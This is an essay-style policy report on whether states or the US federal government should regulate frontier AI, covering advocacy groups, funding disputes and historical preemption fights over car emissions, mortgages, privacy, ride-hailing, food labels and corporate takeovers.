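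Other advocates say disclosure and audits are not enough, because a company can meet both requirements and still build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, argues that no one knows how to control such a system and that building one with current methods would probably kill everyone.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by the institute's researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. They would also track AI chips to detect cheating and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. California's law requires developers of models above its threshold to publish certain information,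 whereas the agreement would forbid those models. The researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

PauseAI, an international campaign group, also wants a treaty, one that would pause the training of the most powerful general models. ControlAI, which began in Britain, has lobbied members of Parliament there for binding rules and wants governments to ban superintelligence.

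The Future of Life Institute supports both a ban on superintelligence and a federal floor. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Eleven months later it signed the letter to the Senate. These positions are compatible if the institute regards audits and state laws as useful until a ban is possible. A group that thinks modest rules make people complacent would have reason to refuse that compromise.

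### The case for acting through the states

Advocates support state regulation partly because states have passed frontier laws while Congress has passed none, and partly because of the laws states could still write. Bullock thinks the existing laws were always meant as a foundation. He expects states to pass laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026 as models become more dangerous. The June draft's freeze until December 2029 would have blocked many of them.

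State laws also give advocates leverage in Washington. Bullock found that the June draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, so California had in effect tested part of the federal text. If advocates gave up the state laws for a weak federal statute, they would also lose their bargaining power with companies that want relief from those laws, and might not regain it for years.

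States can also try different approaches. If the Illinois audits uncover broken promises that California's disclosure rules miss, Congress will have evidence for choosing audits. This argument is weaker for the rarest disasters, because a state could go decades without a catastrophe even under a bad law. Its record would be little evidence of how well the law prevents one.

The main objection to relying on states is that they lack staff and expertise. Bullock points out that the Illinois act does not explicitly authorise any agency to write detailed rules for its audits. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for work by being lenient. A federal regulator could license auditors and remove the lenient ones.

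He makes a similar criticism of California's disclosure rules. xAI satisfies SB 53 with a framework that describes its safety practices briefly and generally, and the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such frameworks.

Even some defenders of state authority would leave frontier safety to the federal government. Keith reports that at the December panel, Doug Fiefia wanted states to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division would protect many state AI laws, but not the ones that safety advocates worked hardest to pass.

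### The case for national and international rules

A federal agency needs years to hire experts and learn how to regulate frontier models. Bullock argues that Congress should start now because AI could become a very serious security problem within ten years, perhaps within two. The federal government has far more money and technical staff than any state, and he thinks it alone can be trusted with high-stakes security work.

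Bullock also cites the improvised federal action against Anthropic on June 12, 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to stop the company from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objects that officials used powers written for other purposes and gave the company no due process, though he does not claim to know whether the decision was right. He expects more decisions of this kind if there is no federal statute.

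States cannot do some kinds of safety work. California could not run a national system of export controls, and the Constitution bars states from making treaties. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the Chip Security Act, a federal bill that would require location checks on advanced AI chips to stop smuggling. The group cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024.

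The federal plan could leave the country for a time with neither state rules nor working federal ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress can displace state laws quickly, but that it could take years to develop ways to measure loss of control and to certify assessors. Delaying the start of preemption would fix this, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has asked for such a delay.

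A federal agency may also have powers it does not use. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the June draft would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it, according to the Washington Examiner. A future administration could revive a neglected agency, but until then states could not enforce laws that Congress had displaced.

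International rules face a harder version of the same problem, because no regulator has authority over both the United States and China. Each government would want proof that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model. Companies often argue against regulation by citing competition with China. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy, replied that Americans should not want to become a surveillance state to win that competition.

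*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by employees and executives of AI companies, also called for international action. It asked for ways to control the pace of automated AI research. This is a milder request than a treaty banning superintelligence, because governments could develop the means to slow research and never use them.

The signatories' position makes the letter both more and less persuasive. They know the technology well, and many would lose money if governments slowed it. But a company that would fall behind if it slowed down alone could keep its lead if its rivals slowed down too. Both a sincere safety advocate and an executive protecting a lead could therefore sign, and readers couldn't tell from the letter which of them would still support a slowdown if their own company lost its lead.

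### What advocates gained in Brussels

Safety advocates in Europe have worked mainly on what the rules say, because the AI Act had mostly settled who makes them. The Future of Life Institute pressed the EU to cover general-purpose systems soon after the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who later signed the institute's statement against superintelligence, chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the Code of Practice.

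The final Code fits safety advocates' priorities better than those of civil rights groups, because the risks that developers must always examine include loss of control but not large-scale discrimination. This happened because Google and Microsoft resisted some rules more than others, and it did not require safety advocates to oppose civil rights groups.

### Coalitions with labour, privacy and consumer groups

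American unions and consumer groups joined safety advocates in opposing the June draft, but often for other reasons. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said in the federation's 2026 statement that the draft failed to protect people's "data, pocketbooks, livelihood, and communities". The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed any preemption of state power over AI development or use, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The AFL-CIO's technology institute worries about automated management and workplace surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026).

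More than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, signed a letter against the draft on June 18. They wrote that some of its provisions were worthwhile but that Congress could pass those separately at any time (Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Bullock worries that people who reject the whole approach underestimate the urgency. Another two years without frontier legislation would matter little to a union that cares most about hiring software, but could matter a great deal to someone who expects dangerous models within that time.

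The July bill could have divided safety advocates from their allies in unions and consumer groups. Obernolte and Trahan limited its preemption to catastrophic risk, which spared most of the laws that unions and consumer groups cared about. The bill still preempted the frontier laws that safety advocates had helped to pass, but their allies had less reason to keep fighting it.

The coalition held together anyway. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies all signed the September letter, which describes advanced AI as a substantial catastrophic risk and "plausibly existential". Safety advocates have supported their allies' causes in return. Encode, for instance, joined Common Sense Media and others in a letter that defended state authority mainly to protect children and consumers.

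These alliances work best when their members want to block something. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the December 2025 defeat of preemption to a coalition that ranged from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to Bernie Sanders. The coalition's members only had to agree that states should keep their powers. To write a federal law, they would have to decide, for example, whether a new agency should spend its first budget on biological weapons tests or on chatbots used by children.

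### The charge about funding

Critics say that companies with a stake in AI regulation and a small circle of wealthy donors pay for much of this advocacy. The clearest link is Anthropic's gift of at least $20 million to Public First Action. Carson leads both that group and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which did not receive the gift but shares the same policy agenda.

Some safety groups are also linked to AI companies through their donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work and has funded the Center for AI Safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI.

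Advocates can point to positions they have taken that conflict with those of AI companies and their leaders. Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to let developers write their own safety plans, but in September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate to take standard-setting away from companies. In 2025 Dario Amodei accepted that a federal standard could supersede state laws, but the groups in the September coalition now reject that trade. The Future of Life Institute received an early donation from Musk and still campaigned against the superintelligence that his company is trying to build.

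This reply is a strong answer to the claim that donors dictate the groups' positions, but a weaker one to the claim that donors decide which groups can afford offices in Washington. A funder can support people who already believe in catastrophic risk without asking them to change their positions, while groups worried about workplace surveillance stay small. Funding also affects how many people make an argument, but not whether it is right. Investors, who have far more money at stake, finance much of the opposing campaign.

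### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Musk sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. In 2025 OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised the plan and ask who was funding them. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53.

Calvin wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home in August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, which Encode co-sponsored. He said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees about the bill, and accused the company of trying to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked his group for a list of everyone it had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

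Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the lawsuit, and that this raised fair questions about who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. He called the subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode and the Midas Project denied receiving money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

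Kwon's explanation better justifies asking Encode about Musk than asking it about a state bill, because Encode's messages to California legislators had little obvious connection to OpenAI's corporate structure. The Midas Project had not filed a brief in the case, so OpenAI had less reason to suspect it of helping Musk. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but a small nonprofit may have to pay lawyers to respond to one even if it has nothing to hide.

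## What earlier technology disputes show

Safety advocates fear that Congress will replace strong state AI laws with a weak federal one. Congress did roughly that with food labels in 2016. In other disputes over who should regulate a product, it let California keep stricter rules, passed nothing, or acted only after a disaster.

### Car emissions and California's exception

California adopted the country's first emission standards for cars in the early 1960s to reduce smog in Los Angeles. Other states seemed likely to follow, and carmakers came to support a single federal standard. Their support is the main example behind the theory that industries seek federal law to protect themselves from state rules. *Regulation of Automotive Air Pollution* notes that manufacturers began fitting pollution controls to all cars only in 1965, when federal legislation was pending.

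In 1967 John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat close to the carmakers, proposed that federal standards override California's. A House committee agreed, but California's representatives from both parties united against the proposal, and the full House restored the state's exception by a wide margin, according to a history from Stanford.

Under the resulting system, only California may write its own standards for new cars, and it needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must grant one unless one of three limited grounds for refusal applies. Other states may copy California's standards, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules (Mondaq, *Clearing The Air*). *Shifting Gears* (Carlson, Hankins and Stein, 2019), a legal brief defending the waiver, calls it one of the most successful examples of American federalism because California can try out a rule before the federal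 government adopts it.

Johnston's rival theory is that developed states wanted federal minimum standards to bind less developed ones. It fits this case less well because Dingell and the carmakers wanted a federal maximum.

Carmakers have sometimes disagreed about which government they want to regulate them. When the first Trump administration tried to withdraw California's waiver in 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen made a voluntary deal with the state, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration. General Motors changed sides in November 2020, weeks after Joe Biden won the presidency, possibly because it expected stricter federal rules anyway. AI developers could make a similar calculation now that Democrats have won Congress.

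An exception for California would give the state more influence over AI than it did over cars. A carmaker can build one version for California and another for the rest of the country, at some cost. A frontier developer trains one model for everyone, so if Congress barred every state except California from regulating that training, California's rule would still apply in practice everywhere. Developers would gain little from such a compromise unless they expected other states' rules to be stricter than California's or to require something different.

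### The attempt to revoke the waivers

In June 2025 Trump signed three congressional resolutions revoking California's most recent waivers. The waivers covered a plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, a requirement to sell more zero-emission trucks, and limits on nitrogen oxides from trucks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate cancel a federal regulation by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. It did so even though the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the Act did not apply, because a waiver is an order on a particular request rather than a regulation.

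California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court ruling, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. In July, an appeals court let three trade groups for carmakers and dealers join the case to defend the resolutions. Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* lists no decision yet on whether the resolutions are valid.

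The administration then targeted older waivers. In June and July 2026 the EPA relabelled six of them as regulations and sent them to Congress. On September 2 a federal judge in Washington, Beryl Howell, ordered the agency to undo this while the case continues. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said federal standards should be "a baseline to protect our future, not a ceiling to limit it" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack*, 2026). The administration appealed, and oil and gas groups backed it, arguing that courts have no power to review the matter (Setty, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*, 2026).

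Howell's order binds the EPA but did not stop Congress from voting. On December 3 the Senate voted 52 to 46 to revoke one of the six, a rule that makes ships in port plug into electric power or capture their exhaust. The House had already agreed, so the resolution needed only Trump's signature. LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026) reported that California was expected to sue. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach had by then spent more than $400 million on shore power.

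SB 53 can't be attacked this way, because California needed no federal permission to pass it. But if a federal AI law gave California a waiver, a later Congress might try to revoke the waiver by a simple majority. States would be safer if the law set minimum standards and explicitly let states exceed them, since changing that provision would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

### Mortgage lending and the 2004 preemption rule

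North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999, and many states followed. Their laws restricted practices such as penalties for early repayment, large final "balloon" payments, and lending without checking whether the borrower could repay. A 1994 federal law set similar limits, but only on very expensive loans, which lenders almost never made.

National banks, which operate under federal charters, asked their own regulator for relief. In August 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) declared that Georgia's lending law did not apply to National City Bank or its subprime subsidiary. In February 2004 the OCC exempted all national banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage credit. State attorneys general objected, but Congress never voted on the rule. *Foreclosing on the Federal Power Grab* (2013) lists federal preemption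 among the causes of the mortgage collapse that followed.

Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, tested whether the exemption made loans riskier. They matched loan records to a federal database that identifies each lender's regulator, which gave them a sample of about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

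Lending standards were falling everywhere, so simply comparing loans from before and after 2004 would mislead. The researchers used independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law, as a comparison group. For each type of lender, they measured how the odds of default changed in states with strong lending laws, relative to national banks' loans in states without such laws. (The odds are the number of loans that default divided by the number that do not.) They also adjusted for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other factors.

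Before the exemption, the odds of default on national banks' fixed-rate refinance loans were 0.653 times as high in the strict states as in the other states. Afterwards they were about 0.86 times as high, which is an increase of roughly 32% in the ratio. The same ratio rose by about 10% for independent companies, and the researchers took this as the general market trend. They therefore attributed a 20% increase in the odds of default to preemption (1.32 / 1.10 = 1.20). If 12 in every 100 such loans would otherwise have defaulted, close to the sample average, about 14 did with preemption.

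The other types of loan showed little or no effect. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the odds of default rose by 1.2% on loans from 2004 and not at all on loans from 2005 and 2006. For house purchases, national banks did about as well as the independent companies or slightly better. The researchers suggest that many state laws barely covered purchase loans, so preemption removed less protection. That is plausible, but it does not explain the small effect on adjustable-rate refinancing. Their conclusion that preemption raised default risk is also broader than their results, which show more than a small effect for only one of the four loan types.

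Evidence on loan terms supports the main finding. Before 2004, the odds that a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing had risky features were 67% lower in the strict states than elsewhere. For loans from 2005 and 2006, they were only about 50% lower. The gap also narrowed for the independent companies, but by much less.

The sample covers only riskier mortgages that lenders had sold to investors and that were still active in December 2006, so it misses any that had already failed. Nearly a quarter of the loans were in California. A programme for state attorneys general at Columbia Law School paid for the work, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010), and attorneys general had an interest in the answer. An academic journal published a later version of the study, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of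 State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012).

Lenders could also move to the more lenient regulator. Ding and colleagues report that JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule, and that national banks bought independent mortgage companies. The Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against abusive loans, says national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007 in the states that had regulated them more strictly.

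After the financial crisis, Congress partly reversed the policy with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act made it harder for the OCC to preempt state law and ended preemption for banks' subsidiaries. It also set national mortgage rules, but DeBold finds that these mostly repeated protections many states already had.

The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement on AI resembles the OCC's rule because in both, an agency claimed to displace state law without a new vote in Congress. The OCC had a much stronger legal position, because national banks get their powers from federal law and AI developers do not. The mortgage case is more relevant to what could happen if Congress removed state frontier laws before federal duties began. But nobody could repeat the study for catastrophic AI risk. Mortgage defaults are common enough for a study to detect a 20% difference. If state laws reduced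 the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1.2% to 1%, detecting the change would take many centuries of records.

### Privacy and the federal law that never came

The privacy dispute involved many of the same companies as the AI one. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid to put a strict privacy measure on California's ballot in 2018. Google, Facebook and large telecoms companies funded the opposition. In June, California's legislators unanimously passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in return for Mactaggart withdrawing his measure. Companies accepted the law partly because legislators can amend an ordinary statute much more easily than one that voters have approved.

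Technology companies and their trade associations soon asked Congress for a national privacy law that would override California's. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have displaced most state privacy laws. California's governor and privacy agency opposed it, and Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker and a San Francisco Democrat, said it did not guarantee Californians the same protections as their own law. The bill never reached a vote in the full House.

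Another bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in 2024. Preemption of state law was again a problem, but so was the right of individuals to sue companies, and House Republican leaders had objections of their own, so a compromise on preemption might not have saved the bill.

Companies had meanwhile started to shape the laws of other states. In 2021, Virginia passed a milder privacy law that only its attorney general could enforce. Reuters reported that year that an Amazon lobbyist had given the bill's sponsor the original draft. Most states that later passed broad privacy laws followed Virginia's structure more closely than California's. This gave companies some of the uniformity they had wanted from Congress, under rules they could accept.

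Frontier AI differs because the first template, California's 2025 law SB 53, was already acceptable to several large developers. They had less need to promote a rival version elsewhere, although OpenAI's brief support for the liability shield in Illinois looked like an attempt to do so. If Newsom's stricter proposals become law, companies could try to persuade other states to keep copying SB 53.

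### Ride-hailing companies against the cities

Uber and Lyft were new to the market when they began to ask for preemption. City governments regulated taxis, often by limiting the number of licences, and established taxi companies had an interest in keeping those rules. Uber and Lyft first operated without taxi licences, gained many satisfied customers, and then asked state governments to write separate rules.

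In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, voted to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft forced a referendum to overturn the requirement and spent more than $8 million on it, but voters rejected their proposal by 56% to 44% in May 2016. Both companies stopped operating in the city. A year later the Texas legislature passed a statewide law that required background checks but not fingerprints, and barred cities from adding their own rules. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin at once.

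Around 40 states eventually limited what cities could require of ride-hailing companies. New York City kept its powers, and in 2018 it capped the number of vehicles and set minimum pay for drivers.

The companies preferred state governments only as long as the states were friendly. In 2019 California passed a law that would have made many drivers employees. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other ride and delivery companies spent about $200 million to win a ballot measure, Proposition 22, that exempted them from the law.

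Start-ups as well as incumbents have sought preemption, so there is a precedent for the campaign for a national AI framework by Andreessen Horowitz, which says it represents start-ups. Uber had two advantages that frontier developers lack. It could leave Austin and lose only its customers there, while a developer that left California would lose its largest state market. Uber's riders also wanted the service back, whereas most voters in 2026 want more regulation of AI.

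### Food labels and the four weeks of Vermont's law

In May 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food from July 2016. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough nearby states joined them. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, the main lobby for large food companies, sued Vermont. It also asked Congress to override state labelling laws and make labels voluntary.

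Vermont has about 0.2% of the American population, yet its law changed packaging across the country. General Mills announced in March 2016 that it would label products nationwide because running a separate supply system for Vermont alone would cost too much. Two months earlier, Campbell Soup had broken with the rest of the industry by supporting a mandatory federal label.

The House had passed a voluntary labelling scheme in 2015, but it failed in the Senate in March 2016. Senators then negotiated a bill that required disclosure but let companies provide it through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. President Obama signed the bill on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect, and it immediately displaced state labelling laws.

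The federal labelling requirement did not apply to most companies until January 2022, because the Agriculture Department first had to write the rules. For more than five years, no state or federal government required the labels. Vermont could have fined a company up to $1,000 a day for each unlabelled product, while the federal department received no power to fine companies or order recalls for a missing disclosure.

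The FRONTIER Act as drafted would also leave a gap between its ban on state rules and most of its federal duties. A missing safety check on a frontier model could matter much more than a missing food label. Mainstream scientific bodies have found approved genetically modified foods as safe to eat as other foods, so a missing label mainly denied shoppers information.

### What the outcomes have in common

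| Dispute | Stricter rules | Who wanted a higher level to decide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | California, early 1960s | Carmakers | Federal ceiling in 1967, with an exception for California that is now in court |
| Mortgage lending | States, from 1999 | National banks | Federal agency exempted the banks in 2004; Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010 |
| Privacy | California, 2018 | Technology companies | No federal law from the 2022 or 2024 bills; milder laws in many other states |
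| Ride-hailing | Cities, including Austin in 2015 | Uber and Lyft | Milder state laws that override most cities |
| Food labels | Vermont, 2014 | Food manufacturers | Federal ceiling in 2016, with a weaker duty that began in 2022 |

In all five disputes, companies turned to a higher level of government after a lower one had adopted or threatened strict rules. This fits the AI industry's behaviour since 2025, but it does not predict what Congress will do.

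A state's size seems to affect whether it can keep stricter rules. California kept its car standards and its privacy law with the help of a large delegation in Congress, while Vermont has only one House member. The three states with frontier AI laws hold 95 of the 435 House seats, but their members may not vote together. In 1967 California's Republicans and Democrats both defended the state's exception for car standards, whereas Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, represents a Californian district.

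Companies may also have to accept federal duties in return for preemption. The Senate refused to replace Vermont's law with a voluntary scheme but accepted a weak compulsory one four months later. The AI dispute seems to be halfway through the same sequence. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the AI moratorium, and a bill that followed a year later combines preemption with federal duties. However, the privacy bills also included new federal duties, and they failed.

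Companies escaped the stricter rules in three of the five cases chosen here (mortgages, ride-hailing and food labels), but these cases cannot show how often companies succeed, because they are well known partly for having gone so far. When companies defeat a state bill before it becomes law, as with SB 1047, Congress may have no law to override. In other cases, companies comply with rules that differ from state to state. All 50 states require companies to tell people about data breaches, starting with California, which passed its law in 2002, and Congress has never replaced those laws with a general national rule.

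To calculate a success rate, a researcher would have to list every strict state law of a certain kind over several decades, including the unremarkable ones, and record what happened to each. The list would also have to include disputes in which companies preferred state regulation to federal regulation, as many managers did when they wanted protection from hostile takeovers.

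## What disputes over corporate control show

In the 1980s many American managers wanted state legislatures, rather than Congress, to decide how outsiders could take over their companies. In a hostile takeover, a bidder tries to buy control of a company against its managers' wishes. The bidder usually makes a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders at a stated price. Successful bidders often replaced the managers, who therefore had strong personal reasons to seek legal protection. The states gave them far more of it than Congress did.

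### The Williams Act and the Illinois law

Congress passed the Williams Act, the main federal law on takeovers, in 1968. The act requires a bidder to disclose who it is, where its money comes from and what it plans to do with the company. The bidder must also give shareholders time to consider the offer and pay the same price to everyone who accepts. Congress wanted to inform shareholders without favoring either the bidder or the company's management.

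State legislators were less neutral, and by 1982, 37 states had takeover laws, many of which slowed bidders down. The Illinois law required a bidder to give 20 days' notice of an offer. During that time the bidder could not put the offer to shareholders, but the target company's managers could campaign against it. State officials could also block an offer they considered unfair, even if the company was chartered in another state.

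In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law because its burden on interstate commerce outweighed its benefit to the state. Three justices also thought the Williams Act preempted the law, but two thought Congress had left states some room to regulate takeovers, according to Ramatowski's *The Williams Act and Preemption of Second Generation State Takeover Legislation*. With preemption still unsettled, states tried again with laws of a different kind.

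### The second generation of laws

Each state's new laws mostly applied to companies it had chartered. By long custom, the state that charters a company governs relations between its shareholders and directors, wherever the company's factories and customers are. Legislators used five main designs for these laws.

| Type of law | How it obstructs a hostile bidder |
|---|---|
| Control share | A bidder that passes a set stake, such as 20%, cannot vote its new shares unless the other shareholders agree |
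| Fair price | A bidder that wins control must pay the remaining shareholders a price set by formula, or win a very large majority of votes |
| Business combination | A bidder must wait several years to merge with the company unless the board approved in advance |
| Directors' duties | Directors may consider workers, suppliers and towns when they reject a high offer |
| Poison pill | Directors may let every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply |

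A poison pill dilutes a bidder's stake. Suppose a bidder buys 20 of a company's 100 shares, and each of the other 80 shares then gives its owner the right to buy one more at half price. If all the owners do so, the bidder's stake falls from 20% to 11%.

Some of these laws addressed a real problem for shareholders. Suppose a company is worth $55 a share, and a bidder offers $60 for 51% of the shares but plans to pay only $40 for the rest later. A shareholder who thinks the bid is too low may still sell, for fear of being left with $40. The bidder then gets the whole company for an average of $50.20 a share. A fair price law prevents this, though it also gives some protection to managers who deserve to lose their jobs.

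### CTS v. Dynamics

Indiana's control share law reached the Supreme Court after Dynamics Corporation of America bid for CTS, an Indiana company, in March 1986, six days after the governor signed the law. The law would not apply automatically until August 1987, but companies could opt in sooner, and CTS did so after the bid. Dynamics owned 9.6% of CTS and wanted 27.5%, which would have taken it past the law's 20% threshold. Under the law, Dynamics could demand a shareholder meeting within 50 days to decide whether its new shares would carry votes.

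Two lower courts ruled against Indiana. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the United States* (1986), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and the federal government also told the Supreme Court that the law violated the Commerce Clause.

The U.S. Supreme Court nonetheless upheld the law in 1987, by six to three. The majority said it did not matter that most hostile bidders came from other states, because Indiana treated local bidders the same way. It also found that a bidder could comply with both the state law and the Williams Act.

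*CTS* partly supports Bullock's view that state AI laws can survive a Commerce Clause challenge if they treat local and outside developers alike. But the justices also relied on Indiana's authority over companies it had chartered. California cannot use that argument when it regulates a model built by a Delaware company.

States acted quickly after the ruling. In June 1987 Minnesota legislators passed a takeover law in a one-day special session, after the local retailer Dayton Hudson learned that a bidder was buying its shares. Delaware, which charters about half of large American companies, followed in 1988 with a relatively mild law. From 1986 to 2009, 35 states passed poison pill laws, according to *Shadow Pills and Long-Term Firm Value*.

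Congress never overrode the state laws restricting takeovers. A former chief economist of the SEC, writing for the Cato Institute, blames the agency's policy of deferring to state legislatures, which gave opponents of takeovers every barrier they wanted. But the agency had opposed Indiana in court and lost.

### Who asked for protection

Roberta Romano, a law professor, studied who promoted the second-generation laws in *The Political Economy of Takeover Statutes* (1987). She traced Connecticut's 1984 law to one local company, the insurer Aetna, which feared a takeover. She found no broad alliance of businesses, unions and towns behind the bill, and very little opposition to it. In other states, too, the sponsor was often a single company that feared or faced a bid.

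Bidders had little influence in state capitals partly because they could not know where they would need it. An investor in New York might bid for a company in Ohio one year and one in Oregon the next, and could hardly keep lobbyists in every state. The target's managers needed a law in only one state, where they knew the legislators and employed some of their constituents.

Most shareholders could not vote in the state either. Suppose a takeover law cuts the value of a $2 billion company by 1%, or $20 million, and state residents own 3% of its shares. Those residents lose $600,000, and shareholders elsewhere lose the other $19.4 million. Sidak and Woodward, who worked on the White House's Council of Economic Advisers while *CTS* was in the courts, criticised Indiana's law for imposing costs on outsiders in this way.

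New York's experience suggests that governors did little to restrain legislators. According to the FTC, the legislature overwhelmingly passed a takeover bill in 1985, and the governor vetoed it on constitutional grounds. He then proposed his own bill, which became law.

### Whether the laws harmed shareholders

Economists tried to measure the harm through share prices. If the market rises by 0.5% when news of a takeover law appears, and an otherwise typical company rises by only 0.2%, the company has an "abnormal return" of -0.3%. One company's abnormal return could be due to chance, but an average over hundreds of companies is more informative.

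*The wealth effects of second-generation state takeover legislation* (Karpoff and Malatesta, 1989) found that when a state's takeover bill was first reported, between 1982 and 1987, companies chartered in that state lost about 0.3% of their market value over two days. For a company worth $1 billion, the loss would be about $3 million. The losses were mainly among companies that had not already adopted their own takeover defences, as one would expect if investors thought the laws made takeovers harder.

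An FTC study of New York's two 1985 bills found a larger loss, of nearly 1%. This came to $1.2 billion across the 94 companies in its sample, or about $13 million each. Such studies can understate the harm if investors expected the law. If investors already thought a law was 70% likely to pass, and it reduced a company's value by 1%, its passage would lower the share price by only 0.3%.

The loss may also have been brief. *Evidence of Market Overreaction to State Antitakeover Legislation* (Pugh and Jahera, 1995) examined laws in 19 states and concluded that any negative effect on prices was temporary.

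Later researchers used the takeover laws as a natural experiment, comparing companies in states with and without a business combination law to see how managers behaved when takeovers were less of a threat. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, showed why this comparison can mislead. A company may already have had protection from another state law or from its own poison pill, in which case the new law changed little. A law passed before the *CTS* decision also might not have survived a court challenge.

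Lobbying also makes a law's effects harder to measure. If Aetna asked for a law because it expected a takeover bid, its later decisions may reflect the threat of that bid instead of the law. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for such facts, the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially.

Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, goes further and finds little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect on companies. This may be because directors could already use a poison pill without a new law. But *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026) treats the pill laws as important because they made directors' right to use a pill more certain. A bidder may avoid a company that has never adopted a pill if it knows the directors could adopt one overnight.

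There is therefore much stronger evidence that managers got the laws they wanted than that those laws changed their companies. The same could prove true of a federal ceiling on state AI laws, which would leave general consumer law in force.

### Europe's optional rules

The European Union tried to set common takeover rules for all its members and largely failed. The European Commission wanted a directive, a law that each member state must put into its own legislation, requiring a company's directors to get shareholders' approval before obstructing a bid. Many German politicians opposed it. After the British company Vodafone took over the German company Mannesmann in 2000, they feared that German managers would have to give up defences that American managers could keep.

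On July 4, 2001, the European Parliament rejected the compromise text of a takeover directive on a tied vote, 273 to 273. The EU adopted a directive in 2004 only by making its two most contested rules optional. One required shareholders to approve a board's defenses against a takeover bid. The other, called the breakthrough rule, suspended certain voting restrictions and special voting rights during a bid. Each country could decide whether to impose these rules, but it had to let companies adopt them voluntarily. It could also let a company drop them when the bidder did not follow them.

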